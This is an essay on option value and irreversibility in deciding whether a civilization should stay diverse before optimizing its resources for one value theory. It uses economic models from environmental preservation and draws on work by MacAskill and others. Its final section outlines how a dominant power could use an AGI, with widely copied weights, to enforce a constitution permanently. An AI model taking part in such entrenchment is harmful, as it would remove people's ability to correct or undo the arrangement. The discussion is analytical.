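# Should a Civilization Stay Diverse Before It Optimizes? Irreversibility, Option Value and the Cost of Delay

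## The argument for variety first, and its six premises

A civilization that can settle other star systems and rebuild the matter it finds there could pick the theory of value it finds most convincing and devote nearly everything within reach to whatever that theory ranks highest. Or it could remain a mixture of peoples who live in different ways and leave the decision for later. The argument for variety first favours the mixture for the time being, on the grounds that a diverse civilization can later devote its resources to whatever proves most valuable, while one that has already done so cannot easily recover the variety and deliberation it gave up.

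The choice affects a great deal of matter and could come early. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) of Forethought estimate that humanity could still affect 20 billion galaxies. They also expect the first periods of space settlement to capture essentially all the resources we will ever have, so whoever writes the rules for those periods may make the choice unintentionally.

### An optimized future and a pluralistic one

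In an optimized future, most resources go toward producing as much as possible of what one theory of value ranks highest. Conversion is the transition to such a future. The standard example of what it would produce is hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. The researcher Carl Shulman introduced the word in a 2012 essay, according to *Hedonium*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum.

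Hedonium, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined it in a 2014 passage reproduced on the quotation page *Hedonium*, would be much stranger than a universe of very happy people. He described an AI whose only goal is pleasure, which turns matter into computers and runs euphoric digital minds on them. To save computing power, it leaves out memory, sense perception, language and every other faculty that pleasure does not require, so perhaps only the reward circuitry remains. It also models the minds coarsely, looks up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, and lets many minds share most of their machinery. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, as one candidate for the best use of resources, a brief and simple experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

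A pluralistic, or diverse, future is one in which many ways of life, moral outlooks and centres of decision coexist and nobody imposes any one of them on all resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an example they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or elsewhere as they please, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything they want short of harming others, and they have a wide range of groups and cultures to join. Bargaining has replaced war, science continues, the Earth is a natural paradise, and animals hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this world as a test case because they think even it could lose most of the value it might have had.

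Whether it would do so depends on what makes a life go well. A hedonist, who thinks only conscious experience counts, could see the common-sense utopia as a tremendous waste of resources that might have supported blissful minds. Someone who holds an objective list view, on which knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty also count, could see almost nothing of worth in the hedonium. Preference-satisfactionism identifies wellbeing with getting what one wants, so on that view the answer depends on what the minds in question want. People who hold these three views rarely disagree about practical advice today, since money, education and health usually serve all their aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that agreement to end in a civilization that can design new kinds of beings.

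Moral uncertainty is being unsure which theory of value is right. Philosophers represent it by assigning each theory a probability, called a credence. A person can think hedonism more likely than any other theory and still give the others substantial probability. On one prominent proposal, she should then treat the choice much like a gamble, weighting each theory's rating of an option by the probability that the theory is right. Philosophers disagree about how to compare one theory's ratings with another's.

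### Variety as an end and variety as a means

Some people would reject a universe of hedonium because they think variety is good in itself. MacAskill develops this thought in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), where he compares two worlds. In Variety, a vast number of individuals lead very good lives and hardly any two are alike. In Homogeneity the same number exist, and each is an exact copy of the best-off individual in Variety. To MacAskill, Variety seems plainly better. Yet almost all prominent views in population ethics (the study of how to compare populations) include two principles that together imply the reverse:

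- Pareto: if two worlds contain the same individuals, and in one of them nobody is worse off and somebody is better off, that world is better.
- Anonymity: two worlds with the same number of individuals at each level of welfare are equally good.

Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off member gives a world that is better than Variety, by Pareto. This new world has the same number of individuals at the same level as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good, by Anonymity. Homogeneity must therefore be better than Variety.

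MacAskill responds by amending the principles. On his Saturation View, further copies of an experience add less and less value once the world contains many like it. His toy model is a grid of nine cells, each representing a type of experience, and the welfare of most types spreads to neighbouring cells as well as their own. A cell that receives an amount *x* of welfare adds *x*/(*x* + 1) to the value of the world, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Welfare from a single type can reach six cells at most, so the value of a monoculture stays below 6 however many copies it contains, while that of a varied world can approach 9.

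A civilization that became certain of this view would have no reason to remain undecided. It would set about producing the widest possible range of wonderful experiences. The result would be varied, but it would also be an optimized future, since one theory would govern the use of most resources. To distinguish it from a pluralistic future, one would have to ask whether separate groups still held the power to decide and could still choose something else, because counting the ways of life in it would not show the difference.

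The argument for variety first treats variety as a means, so it does not require variety to have value of its own. MacAskill mentions two ways variety could be useful. It supports exploration and learning, and it serves as a hedge, because a world with many kinds of things in it is more likely to contain some of what is really valuable. Hedging is different from keeping a choice open. A civilization that permanently divides its galaxies, some for art and friendship and some for bliss, secures part of the value whichever theory is true, even if nobody learns anything more about ethics. Keeping the choice open helps only if somebody learns more and acts on it, but then most of the resources, rather than just a share, can go to the right use. So a person who leans towards hedonism and does not value diversity for its own sake can accept the argument, as long as she is less than certain of her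 hedonism.

### The six premises

In full, the argument runs:

1. Nobody yet knows which use of resources is best.
2. A diverse civilization can convert later.
3. An optimized civilization cannot go back.
4. Waiting teaches something that bears on the choice.
5. Delay costs little.
6. Those who decide later will decide well.

Therefore a civilization should stay diverse first and convert, if at all, afterwards.

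The conclusion is about the order of steps. A civilization that deliberated for ten thousand years would fully comply with it whether it then filled its galaxies with hedonium or found no good reason to do so. The conclusion does not imply that variety is the final goal or that every existing practice deserves protection. A civilization can outlaw cruelty and still contain many moral outlooks and many centres of decision-making.

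### Why the argument needs all six

If a civilization knew what was best, waiting would only postpone it. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, asks the reader to imagine a fully reliable genie who will grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might pick a future that seemed the most desirable then but was in fact dismally flawed. In an interview excerpted by the forum contributor MichaelA (2020) in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was morally serious and far ahead of his time on many issues, yet defended slavery. Premise 1 requires more than ignorance, because if every credible theory ranked the same future first, a civilization could convert its resources without knowing which theory was true. The premise has to mean that credible theories disagree widely about the best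 use of resources, as the hedonist and the objective list theorist do.

Premises 2 and 3 together make the choice lopsided. Without premise 3, a civilization could treat conversion as an experiment. It could act on its best guess, look at the result and start over if disappointed, and it might learn more that way than by debating. Hedonium seems unlikely to allow this, because nobody in it remembers, speaks or plans.

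Without premise 2, the diverse civilization would be stuck too, just in a different state. This is the danger of lock-in, in which a set of values, an institution or a distribution of power persists indefinitely and closes off alternatives. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* lists early lock-in among the things that could prevent later generations from producing a mostly great future, even if they wanted one. Lock-in can happen without anyone trying to optimize. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a rule that gives star systems to whoever arrives first, and another that gives everyone alive an equal share with little scope for trade. Either pattern of ownership could persist after people changed their minds about how to use the resources. Premise 2 is also in tension with the safeguards a diverse civilization would want in the meantime, because rules strong enough to stop one faction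 from converting everything early might still be in force when nearly everybody wanted to convert.

If waiting taught the civilization nothing, it would end its long deliberation with the credences it began with, make the choice it would have made at the start, and bear any losses from the delay. Premise 4 therefore requires that waiting produce knowledge that could change the choice, not just more knowledge. Economists have a formula for the value of such knowledge to someone facing an irreversible decision, which they call quasi-option value. MacAskill acknowledges in the same interview that his case for moral research assumes people can make at least some progress in moral philosophy.

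Premise 5 is that the losses from waiting are small compared with the gains from learning. While people deliberate, energy that could have supported good lives is lost, including starlight that nobody uses. Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that this is a loss on many views besides hedonism. For example, it is a loss to someone who values meaningful relationships, noble character and aesthetic appreciation, provided she thinks a good life matters just as much when many others exist or when it comes later. Waiting also has a hazard rate, the chance per year of a disaster or a lock-in that destroys the option altogether. Even a small yearly chance adds up over thousands of years.

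Premise 6 concerns the people who inherit the choice, who could be wiser than the present generation or a good deal worse. Some writers have defended human survival partly on the ground that our descendants could always decide to stop existing if things went badly. In *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, MichaelA replies that the inhabitants of a dystopian world would probably lack either the ability or the motivation to make that decision. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, adds that if careful and altruistic people control the future, most of the bad outcomes are already ruled out. Both objections also apply to conversion. If a later generation kept every possibility open and then chose out of greed or dogma, waiting would have gained nothing, and an earlier generation with better motives might have done better to act on its own uncertain judgement.

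### Where the argument comes from

The reasoning began with wild land. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but it cannot make a dammed valley wild again. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, addressed a complaint that economists had treated pollution damage as certain when it was probabilistic. According to a summary that the Maxwell School at Syracuse University gives its students, they found that land should be irreversibly converted to other uses more slowly when the future value of a natural amenity is uncertain. Claude Henry published a paper on what he called the irreversibility effect the same year. These economists were unsure how much people would later value a wilderness. The argument for variety first extends their reasoning to doubt about the standard of value itself. This is a considerable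 extension, because later demand can show what a park is worth to its visitors, but we have no comparable way to learn which ethical theory is true.

Bostrom's 2003 paper gave a reason against waiting by treating delay as an opportunity cost. But he concluded that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, because even a slight change in the probability that people ever settle the universe matters more than a change in when they do. In 2013 he turned to moral uncertainty, writing that people who are profoundly unsure of their ultimate aims should see "great option value" in preserving their ability to recognize value and steer towards it. He thought humanity would first need better judgement, a greater ability to coordinate, more technology and resources, and values that had not been corrupted along the way. Judgement bears on premise 4, coordination and technology on premise 2, and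 uncorrupted values on premise 6.

In interviews from 2018 onwards, MacAskill spoke of "moral option value" and proposed a long reflection, a long and safe period for working out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps such as spreading to the stars. Toby Ord brought the idea to a wider readership in *The Precipice* (2020). MacAskill has since placed it under a broader heading in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which defines a viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is already heading for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody can yet say what that future looks like. Arel (2025), in *Viatopia and Buy-In*, had already used the word for an intermediate state that helps humanity converge on the best futures. MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia might require includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible and having enough stability that nobody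 can easily overturn the arrangements. He would therefore have a civilization entrench its openness while it decides other questions.

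## How the value of keeping a choice open is calculated

It makes sense for a civilization to lock in openness only if keeping a choice open is worth more than the best decision it could make today. In the 1970s economists worked out how to measure that difference for wild land. The same calculation applies almost unchanged to a whole civilization, but it is much harder to say what the numbers measure.

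### A tract of wild land

A planner has to decide how much of a wild tract to develop now and how much to develop later. Arrow and Fisher modelled this decision in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate it in simpler notation. The model has two periods, and development is permanent. The planner knows what development would bring in the first period, but not what the tract would be worth in the second. Benefits are proportional to the area developed, so if one hectare is worth developing, all of them are, and she chooses between developing the whole tract and developing none of it.

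The model also assumes that information about the second period arrives between the two periods, whatever the planner has done with the land. Fisher and Hanemann think this is realistic for most conservation decisions, because the main unknown is what the wild land might yield. Botanists find that out by studying plants, which doesn't require clearing the forest.

Let *P* be what the tract will be worth in the second period if it is still wild, and *D* what it will be worth developed. E[ ] stands for the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A planner who develops at once can look forward to E[*D*], and later news cannot help her. If she leaves the land wild and expects no news, she will compare the two averages and take the higher, so she can look forward to max(E[*P*], E[*D*]). If she leaves it wild and does expect news, she will take whichever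 turns out to be higher, and on average that gives her E[max(*P*, *D*)]. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it:

quasi-option value = E[max(*P*, *D*)] − max(E[*P*], E[*D*])

The value of keeping a choice open can never be negative, because a planner who receives new information can ignore it and do what she would have done anyway. The value is positive whenever some of the information she might receive would change her decision. The OECD says in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that the concept applies when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

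Fisher and Hanemann apply the formula to a partly invented case. Botanists had found a wild relative of corn in the Sierra de Manantlán, a mountain range in western Mexico. The plant grows back every year and resists several major corn viruses. If breeders could transfer these traits to ordinary corn, farmers everywhere would benefit, but only if nobody had developed the land first. Fisher and Hanemann gave the wild tract a 25% chance of yielding any benefit, up to $6.82 billion a year. They gave a competing development project a 90% chance of paying off, up to $7 billion. The expected future benefits were $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development.

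The quasi-option value is $0.328 billion, so the planner should develop the land at once only if the advantage in the first period is larger than that. If she looked only at the averages, she would develop it for any immediate advantage. The quasi-option value is much smaller than the average benefit of preservation because waiting helps only when the wild land turns out to be worth more than the project. In general, quasi-option value is the expected size of the mistakes that a planner avoids by choosing later.

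### Why the result does not depend on risk aversion

The formula does not require the planner to be averse to risk. Someone indifferent between a certain $100 and a coin toss for $200 or nothing would calculate the same quasi-option value as anyone else with the same beliefs.

Economists had already used the term "option value" for something that does depend on attitudes to risk. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) credits Burton Weisbrod with introducing it in 1964. Weisbrod considered people who are unsure whether they will want a good, or whether it will still be available. They may value its continued availability at more than the expected value of consuming it. A woman might pay more each year to keep a park open than her visits are worth on average, much as she pays for insurance. *The Relevance of Option Value in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Reiling and Anderson) reviews the long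 dispute that followed, including a proof by Cicchetti and Freeman that this extra value is positive and a challenge to it by Schmalensee. By the time of *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), economists generally agreed that the extra value could be positive or negative. Paying for access can add to a person's risks as well as reduce them, for example if the bill comes in a year when she is short of money and has no wish to visit.

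Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their concept from Weisbrod's, though many of their successors have dropped the prefix. The distinction matters for the argument for variety first because quasi-option value is part of expected value, so a hedonist who simply maximizes expected value has to count it. If the case for waiting rested on caution instead, she could reply that caution is a matter of temperament and that she does not share it.

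### The same calculation for a civilization

When the model is applied to a civilization, the resources within its reach replace the tract, conversion replaces development, and the news is about ethics. Suppose the civilization is 60% confident that uniform bliss, a universe of hedonium, is best, and 40% confident that variety is. The payoffs below are invented for illustration and cover the whole future.

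| | If uniform bliss is best (60%) | If variety is best (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert now | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Stay diverse for ever | 20 | 100 | 52 |
| Wait, learn which is best, then choose | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Neither of the low payoffs is zero. A universe of bliss still contains pleasure, which a believer in variety can value a little, and the happy people in a diverse universe feel some of what the hedonist is after. The expected values follow directly:

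- Converting now: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64.
- Staying diverse for ever: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 100 = 52.
- Waiting with perfect learning: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 100.

If the civilization had to choose once and for all today, it should convert. But if it can wait without losing anything and find out which theory is true, waiting is worth 100. If it waited and learned nothing, it could still convert and get 64. The quasi-option value is therefore 100 − 64 = 36.

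Those 36 points are the 40% chance that conversion is a mistake multiplied by the 90 points the mistake would lose. The payoff of 20 does not affect this result. If a hedonist insisted that a diverse universe is close to worthless and changed the 20 to 0, the value of staying diverse forever would fall from 52 to 40. Waiting would still be worth 100, because a civilization that waits and then learns that bliss is best would convert.

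The quasi-option value depends heavily on the credences. It would fall to 9 if the civilization were 90% confident in bliss, and to 0.9 at 99%. It is greatest, at about 42, when the credence in bliss is about 53%, where converting now and staying diverse forever are equally good bets. By this calculation, people who are almost sure of their ethics have very little reason to wait unless they are first persuaded that they are overconfident.

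### How much delay the civilization can afford

Waiting will probably reduce what the civilization can achieve. Suppose it does so by a fixed percentage, whichever theory is true. Waiting with perfect learning is then worth 100 minus that percentage, and it stops being better than converting now when the loss reaches 36%. A 36% chance that a disaster destroys everything during the wait lowers expected value by the same amount.

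| Loss from waiting | Waiting with learning | Waiting without learning | Quasi-option value | Gain or loss compared with converting now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 64 | 36 | +36 |
| 20% | 80 | 51.2 | 28.8 | +16 |
| 36% | 64 | 41.0 | 23.0 | 0 |
| 40% | 60 | 38.4 | 21.6 | −4 |

In the last row the quasi-option value is still well above zero, yet the civilization does better to convert at once because the benefit of converting is large enough to outweigh it. The economist A. Myrick Freeman confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation in a 1984 article that disputed Arrow and Fisher's results. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, replied that quasi-option value is always positive in a model like theirs, while the net benefit of preserving the land may not be. They added that Arrow and Fisher had never claimed otherwise.

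They did agree with Freeman that quasi-option value comes out of a properly structured analysis and is not a separate benefit that one can estimate and add to the others. An analyst who has worked out that waiting is worth 100 has already counted the 36, and adding "option value" would count it twice. The concept is useful mainly for correcting people who replace uncertain quantities with their averages and forget that they will know more later.

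Other economists measure the net gain directly. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in a 1994 book on investment, compare an opportunity to invest with a financial option. They define its option value as what the investor gains from being able to postpone, beyond the best she could do if she had to invest now or never. In the example, this is the last column of the table, with the −4 replaced by zero because nobody is forced to wait. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two concepts were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, worked out the general relation between them. In the example, they agree only when nothing is lost by waiting.

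Traeger also warns against comparing the quasi-option value alone with the expected profit from investing now. Suppose a project costs 1 and is equally likely to pay back 4 or nothing, so its expected profit today is 1. An investor who waits one period to learn the outcome invests only in the good case, for an expected profit of 1.5, discounted for the delay. She should wait if a unit of profit next period is worth more than two-thirds of a unit today. The quasi-option value here is at most 0.5, so comparing it with the expected profit of 1 would wrongly lead her to conclude that she should never wait. This comparison omits the value of still being able to invest later, even without news, which Traeger calls the simple option value.

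Converting now beats staying diverse forever by 12 points. A civilization that waits keeps those 12 points, because it can still convert later on its best guess. It is easy to make the same oversight here and count them as a loss from waiting. If delay causes no loss, the simple option value is 12 and the quasi-option value is 36, so waiting is 48 points better than permanent diversity.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the Concept of Option Value*, showed that quasi-option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole but bounded by it. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 paper makes clear that quasi-option value is at least as large as the value of information. Quasi-option value is what the news is worth to a civilization that has waited. The value of information is what the prospect of learning adds to the best available plan, which may be to convert at once and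 never use the news. At a loss of 20%, learning raises the value of the best plan from 64 to 80, a gain of 16, while the quasi-option value is 28.8. At a loss of 40%, the prospect of learning adds nothing because the civilization ought to convert now anyway, but the quasi-option value is still 21.6.

### The common scale

All of these calculations set the best outcome under each theory at 100 points, which assumes that 100 points of value according to hedonism equal 100 points according to a theory that prizes variety. The calculations do not justify this assumption. The problem of comparing values hardly arises with wild land, because planners can express both corn harvests and timber in dollars.

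The result can depend on the scale used for each theory's payoffs. A hedonist might argue that far more is at stake if her theory is true, because there is no limit to how much bliss a galaxy can hold, and multiply the hedonist payoffs by ten. Converting now is then worth 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 10 = 604, and waiting with perfect learning is worth 640. The quasi-option value is still 36, because waiting still avoids a 40% chance of losing 90 points. But waiting is now better only if it loses less than about 5.6% of the total value, compared with 36% before. If a believer in variety instead multiplied her own payoffs by ten, waiting would be worth 460 and converting now only 100, so waiting would be better even if it lost three-quarters of the total value.

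Two civilizations could therefore agree on every fact and every credence and still disagree about whether to wait. Philosophers who reject all comparisons between moral theories would say there is no correct figure, and that the example can show only how the parts of the argument fit together.

### When waiting is worth nothing

A wait that brings no news leaves the civilization with 64 points, less the cost of the delay. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, point out that information has no economic value when it doesn't change people's beliefs or when they are no longer free to act on it. Information that does change beliefs is also worthless if it can't change the decision. For example, if centuries of debate could only shift the credence in bliss from 60% to 55% or 65%, the debate would have no value, because converting is the better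 bet at any credence above about 53%.

The model also assumes that people can learn without converting anything. Freeman and, independently, Miller and Lad questioned this assumption, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted the point in their 1985 reply. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil beneath the seabed, and if only development can produce the information, the case for some development is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann then asked how much development is needed. A few exploratory wells may be enough, and drilling them does not commit the company to developing the whole field. Similarly, if nobody can judge hedonium until some exists, that is at most a reason to make a small amount of it.

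Waiting can also be irreversible if nobody can change the rules that protect variety by the time people want to convert. The civilization then has a permanently diverse future worth 52, less than the 64 it could have had by converting at the start.

Fisher and Hanemann's 1986 paper studies a case where doing nothing is the irreversible choice. When farms and towns pour nutrients into a lake, algae spread, and the trout may never return even after the pollution stops, because another species has taken their place. The paper extends the original model to three periods and finds that the correction for future learning becomes the difference between the value of later information to a planner who controls pollution today and its value to one who does not. In the original model, one of these values was zero because later information was useless to someone who had already developed the land. When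 both choices leave some room to react, the difference can be positive or negative.

The prospect of learning is certain to favour immediate action only in what Fisher and Hanemann call a critical period, when a planner who fails to act expects that acting later would never pay, whatever she learns. If the damage becomes irreversible only after a lag, a planner who does nothing can still use some of what she learns, and the prospect of learning may strengthen or weaken the case for early action. Fisher and Hanemann suspected that information would usually be worth more to the planner who protects the lake, but they thought only case studies could settle the question.

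The argument for variety first assumes that a civilization can use everything it learns if it waits and nothing it learns if it converts. Neither assumption has to be quite true. If conversion took thousands of years and people could halt it partway, a civilization that had started converting could also use part of what it learned, and the advantage of waiting over converting now would be less than 36 points. Whether a decision is irreversible in the economic sense depends on whether anyone would ever find it worthwhile to go back. Fisher and Hanemann mention a steel mill on a lakeshore, which its owners could physically turn into a bowling alley. Building the mill is still irreversible in this sense if nobody expects that the change would ever pay.

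Graham-Tomasi reports a definition by Jones and Ostroy that allows for such matters of degree. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given cost of switching, it can reach every destination the other can, and perhaps more. A diverse civilization is therefore more flexible if it can become anything an optimized one can, at no greater cost. If conversion required unanimous consent, the diverse civilization would have many more destinations open to it but might be unable to reach hedonium at any cost, in which case neither position would count as more flexible.

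### Opposing irreversibilities

Climate policy gave economists a case where both acting and waiting are hard to reverse. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, which is a reason to emit less until we know how much harm they do. But equipment for cutting emissions is hard to use for anything else, which is a reason to build less of it until we know whether we need it. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed the tension between these effects and separated both from risk aversion. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, describe two thresholds that govern policy in such cases, one environmental and one economic. The OECD gives the example of fishing fleets, since a trawler has little use except fishing.

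The institutions that keep a civilization diverse resemble this equipment. Treaties between star systems, guaranteed property rights and vetoes for minorities protect the option only if people trust them, and people trust them because they are difficult to change. The civilization may not be able to recover what it invests in building them. So the prospect of learning is a reason to avoid early conversion, and also a reason to make the protection of variety no more permanent than necessary. Which reason is stronger depends on how much each mistake would lose and how hard it would be to correct. In the example, mistaken conversion loses 90 points with a probability of 40%, for an expected loss of 36, while being stuck with diversity when bliss is best loses 80 points with a probability of 60%, for an expected loss of 48. A civilization that had to choose permanently between the two would therefore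 have a lower expected loss if it converted.

### Converting only a part

In the original model, developing part of the land is never better than developing all or none of it, because each hectare adds the same amount. The same holds for the example as it stands. When delay loses nothing, each tenth of its resources that the civilization converts early lowers the expected value by 3.6 points, so it should convert none early. Hanemann warned that some of his conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose any level of development between nothing and everything.

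Economists who study this harder problem usually ask whether a planner who expects better information will keep more of the land wild than one who does not. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, found that under their model's assumptions, if a tract can be divided, the share worth preserving is larger when the passage of time brings information. More general models can give a different answer. Graham-Tomasi shows that unless the model is restricted further, the correction for learning can have either sign. Flexibility makes information more valuable, but that gain has to exceed the cost of flexibility.

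In 1980 Larry Epstein found a sufficient condition for better information to justify keeping more land undeveloped. The condition is that the curve of the value of one more undeveloped unit, plotted against the probability the planner gives to some hypothesis, bends upwards. On such a curve, the average of the values at two points is higher than the value midway between them. Better information spreads beliefs out, moving some planners towards certainty that the hypothesis is true and others towards certainty that it is false. It therefore raises the average value of one more undeveloped unit, so the planner should keep more of the land undeveloped.

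Graham-Tomasi proves that this condition holds in his own models of forests, fisheries and fossil fuels, where the prospect of better information changes what the planner should do only if some of the possible news would make her regret earlier extraction and other news would not. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, conclude that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognized, but they also find that it fails when people are very unwilling to substitute benefits in one period for benefits in another. A civilization would be in a similar position if its present members insisted on some of the benefits of conversion for themselves and regarded even much larger benefits for their descendants as a poor replacement. The prospect of better ethics later might then not be a reason to convert less now.

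### Not knowing what one will want

Arrow and Fisher's planner is missing facts about plants and prices, whereas a civilization could have every relevant fact about hedonium and still lack a ranking of the outcomes.

David Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modelled this kind of choice as choosing a menu and then a dish from it. Someone who reserves a table in the morning and orders in the evening may prefer a restaurant that serves both fish and lamb to one that serves only her current favourite, even though she will eat only one dish. Kreps assumed that adding dishes never makes a menu worse, and that dishes which add nothing to a menu also add nothing to a longer version of it. He proved that anyone whose preferences over menus meet these conditions chooses as if she had a list of tastes she might turn out to have, and valued each menu by adding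 up how good its best dish would be for each taste.

Applying the procedure to the example gives the same figures as before. The civilization may come to prefer bliss or variety. The menu with both conversion and diversity scores 60 + 40 = 100, the menu with only conversion scores 60 + 4 = 64, and the menu with only diversity scores 12 + 40 = 52. The calculation requires only that the civilization be unsure which ranking it will end up with, not that an outside event reveal a fact about the world.

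Kreps's theorem also shows why the common scale is hard to establish. The 60 points for bliss could come from a 60% probability and a payoff of 100, or from a 6% probability and a payoff of 1,000, and no one could tell which by watching the civilization choose between menus. Its choices would show how much weight it gives each theory overall, but not how much of that weight comes from credence and how much from the size of the stakes.

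In the early 1990s, Andrea Beltratti, Graciela Chichilnisky and Geoffrey Heal applied the idea of uncertain future preferences to the environment. They asked what an environmental asset is worth now if nobody knows how much future generations will care about it. They found that this uncertainty can be a powerful reason for conservation, and that under certain conditions it amounts to discounting future benefits at a lower rate. Unlike Arrow and Fisher's result, the minimum they derived for the option value depends on the degree of risk aversion.

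Models of uncertain preferences are closer to moral uncertainty than models of uncertain harvests are, but they leave out the possibility that the later chooser is mistaken. A diner who finds in the evening that she wants lamb cannot be wrong about that, but a civilization that finds after ten thousand years that it wants bliss could be, because its members might have been worn down, misled or selected for that opinion. Kreps's formula would still assign the full 60 points, since it counts whatever the later chooser prefers as best. His assumption that a longer menu is never worse also depends on trusting the later chooser, and it fails if whoever inherits the choice would use the extra options badly.

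## Why an optimized future would be hard to undo

Waiting beats converting now by 36 points because the example treats a mistaken conversion as permanent. If variety turns out to be best, the civilization that converted has 10 points and can never have more. If it could instead go back, recover everything and lose nothing on the way, converting now would be worth 100, the same as waiting, and there would be no reason to wait.

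An optimized future could be hard to undo for several unrelated reasons. Converting resources to the optimized use consumes energy and erases whatever nobody recorded. It may leave nobody able to reconsider, or hand control to institutions and machines whose purpose is to keep the conversion going. An archive, a reserve of untouched resources and a surviving group of people who still deliberate would each solve only some of these problems.

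### Spent energy and missing records

Matter is the easiest thing to recover, because a computer that runs blissful experiences still consists of ordinary atoms that a later engineer could build into something else. But once computers have used the energy in starlight, they give it off as low-temperature heat, from which nobody can extract much further work. A civilization that regrets its hedonium after a billion years has lost all the energy the hedonium consumed in that time. An archive cannot recover that energy. A reserve helps in proportion to its size, and deliberators help only by noticing the mistake sooner.

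Distance would make an optimized future harder to stop once it began spreading through space. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill suggests that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies outside it. Each could carry an AI and tiny robots that build up an industrial base on arrival. If the craft traveled at 99% of the speed of light and their owners changed their minds a century after launch, a radio message would take until about 10,000 years after launch to overtake them. Craft bound for other galaxies would still be on their way, but those bound for nearby stars would have arrived long before and started building.

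In MacAskill's version, the robots also build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. This matters a good deal for premise 3, because a civilization that has sent out its machines can call off most of a conversion only if they have receivers. The receivers surely take only a tiny share of the resources.

Cultures, species and minds disappear in another way, because what makes each distinctive is information. If nobody wrote a language down or sequenced a beetle's genome, no amount of energy will bring either back. The right remedy is an archive, which could be much better than any library. MacAskill expects that people will be able to copy digital minds perfectly and move them between machines, so a civilization might store a whole city's inhabitants before dismantling the city. But archives contain only what somebody thought worth storing, and people sure enough of hedonism to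 convert everything early have little motive to record thoroughly what they are replacing.

An archive also can't hold the cultures that would have arisen later, and this may be the larger loss. In his draft on the Saturation View for Forethought, MacAskill argues that many goods get special value from existing at all, so the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* was worth more than any replica, and the first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. If he is right, a recorded culture that later generations revive has already contributed much of its value by existing once, while the cultures that conversion prevented have contributed nothing.

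### Nobody left to reconsider

Even if plenty of energy remains and the archive is complete, someone still has to open the archive. Nothing in hedonium could notice an error, and its blissful minds would have no complaints that might lead anyone else to look for one. If only hedonium exists, the energy reserve and the archive are useless, however large they are.

A surviving group of deliberators would fill this gap if they controlled enough resources to act on their conclusions and were still capable of changing their minds. MacAskill describes several technologies that could take this second ability away. One is precise self-modification. Today people can alter their own convictions only clumsily, by changing their friends or their reading, but digital people could edit the code or the neural weights (the numerical settings of a neural network) that store their beliefs. A religious zealot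 might choose a certainty that no evidence could shake, and a party loyalist might choose never to waver, to prove his loyalty. MacAskill doubts that only extremists would do this, since communities might strongly pressure their members to adopt a permanent abhorrence of whatever the prevailing morality condemns. Some preferences would also be self-sustaining. A man who makes himself want to obey his religious teacher, and to go on wanting it, will see no reason to undo the change.

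The rulers could also stay in power indefinitely. MacAskill asks the reader to imagine that in the 1950s Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained a close imitation of it, and then staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Even if leaders die, they might design successors who agree with them. MacAskill thinks the subjects of a future dictatorship would more likely approve of it than secretly hate it, as the characters in *The Handmaid's Tale* do, because its rulers would have designed them to approve, and so the regime would not need to spy on them.

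The physicist Max Planck suggested that science usually advances because older scientists die and a new generation takes over. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If it does, the people who converted the galaxies would be poor judges, a million years later, of whether they had been right. To judge this well, the survivors would have to include newcomers whose makers had left their moral opinions open.

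### Machines that preserve a goal

A converted universe would probably contain some planners, since somebody or something has to keep the computers running. MacAskill explains how such caretakers could hold a society to one purpose indefinitely, following an argument in *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Assume that a single country, company, coalition or world government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. In MacAskill's Forethought essay, it proceeds as follows:

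1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. It puts that AGI in charge, or designs all military and police machines to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building machines that would not.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights in many places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
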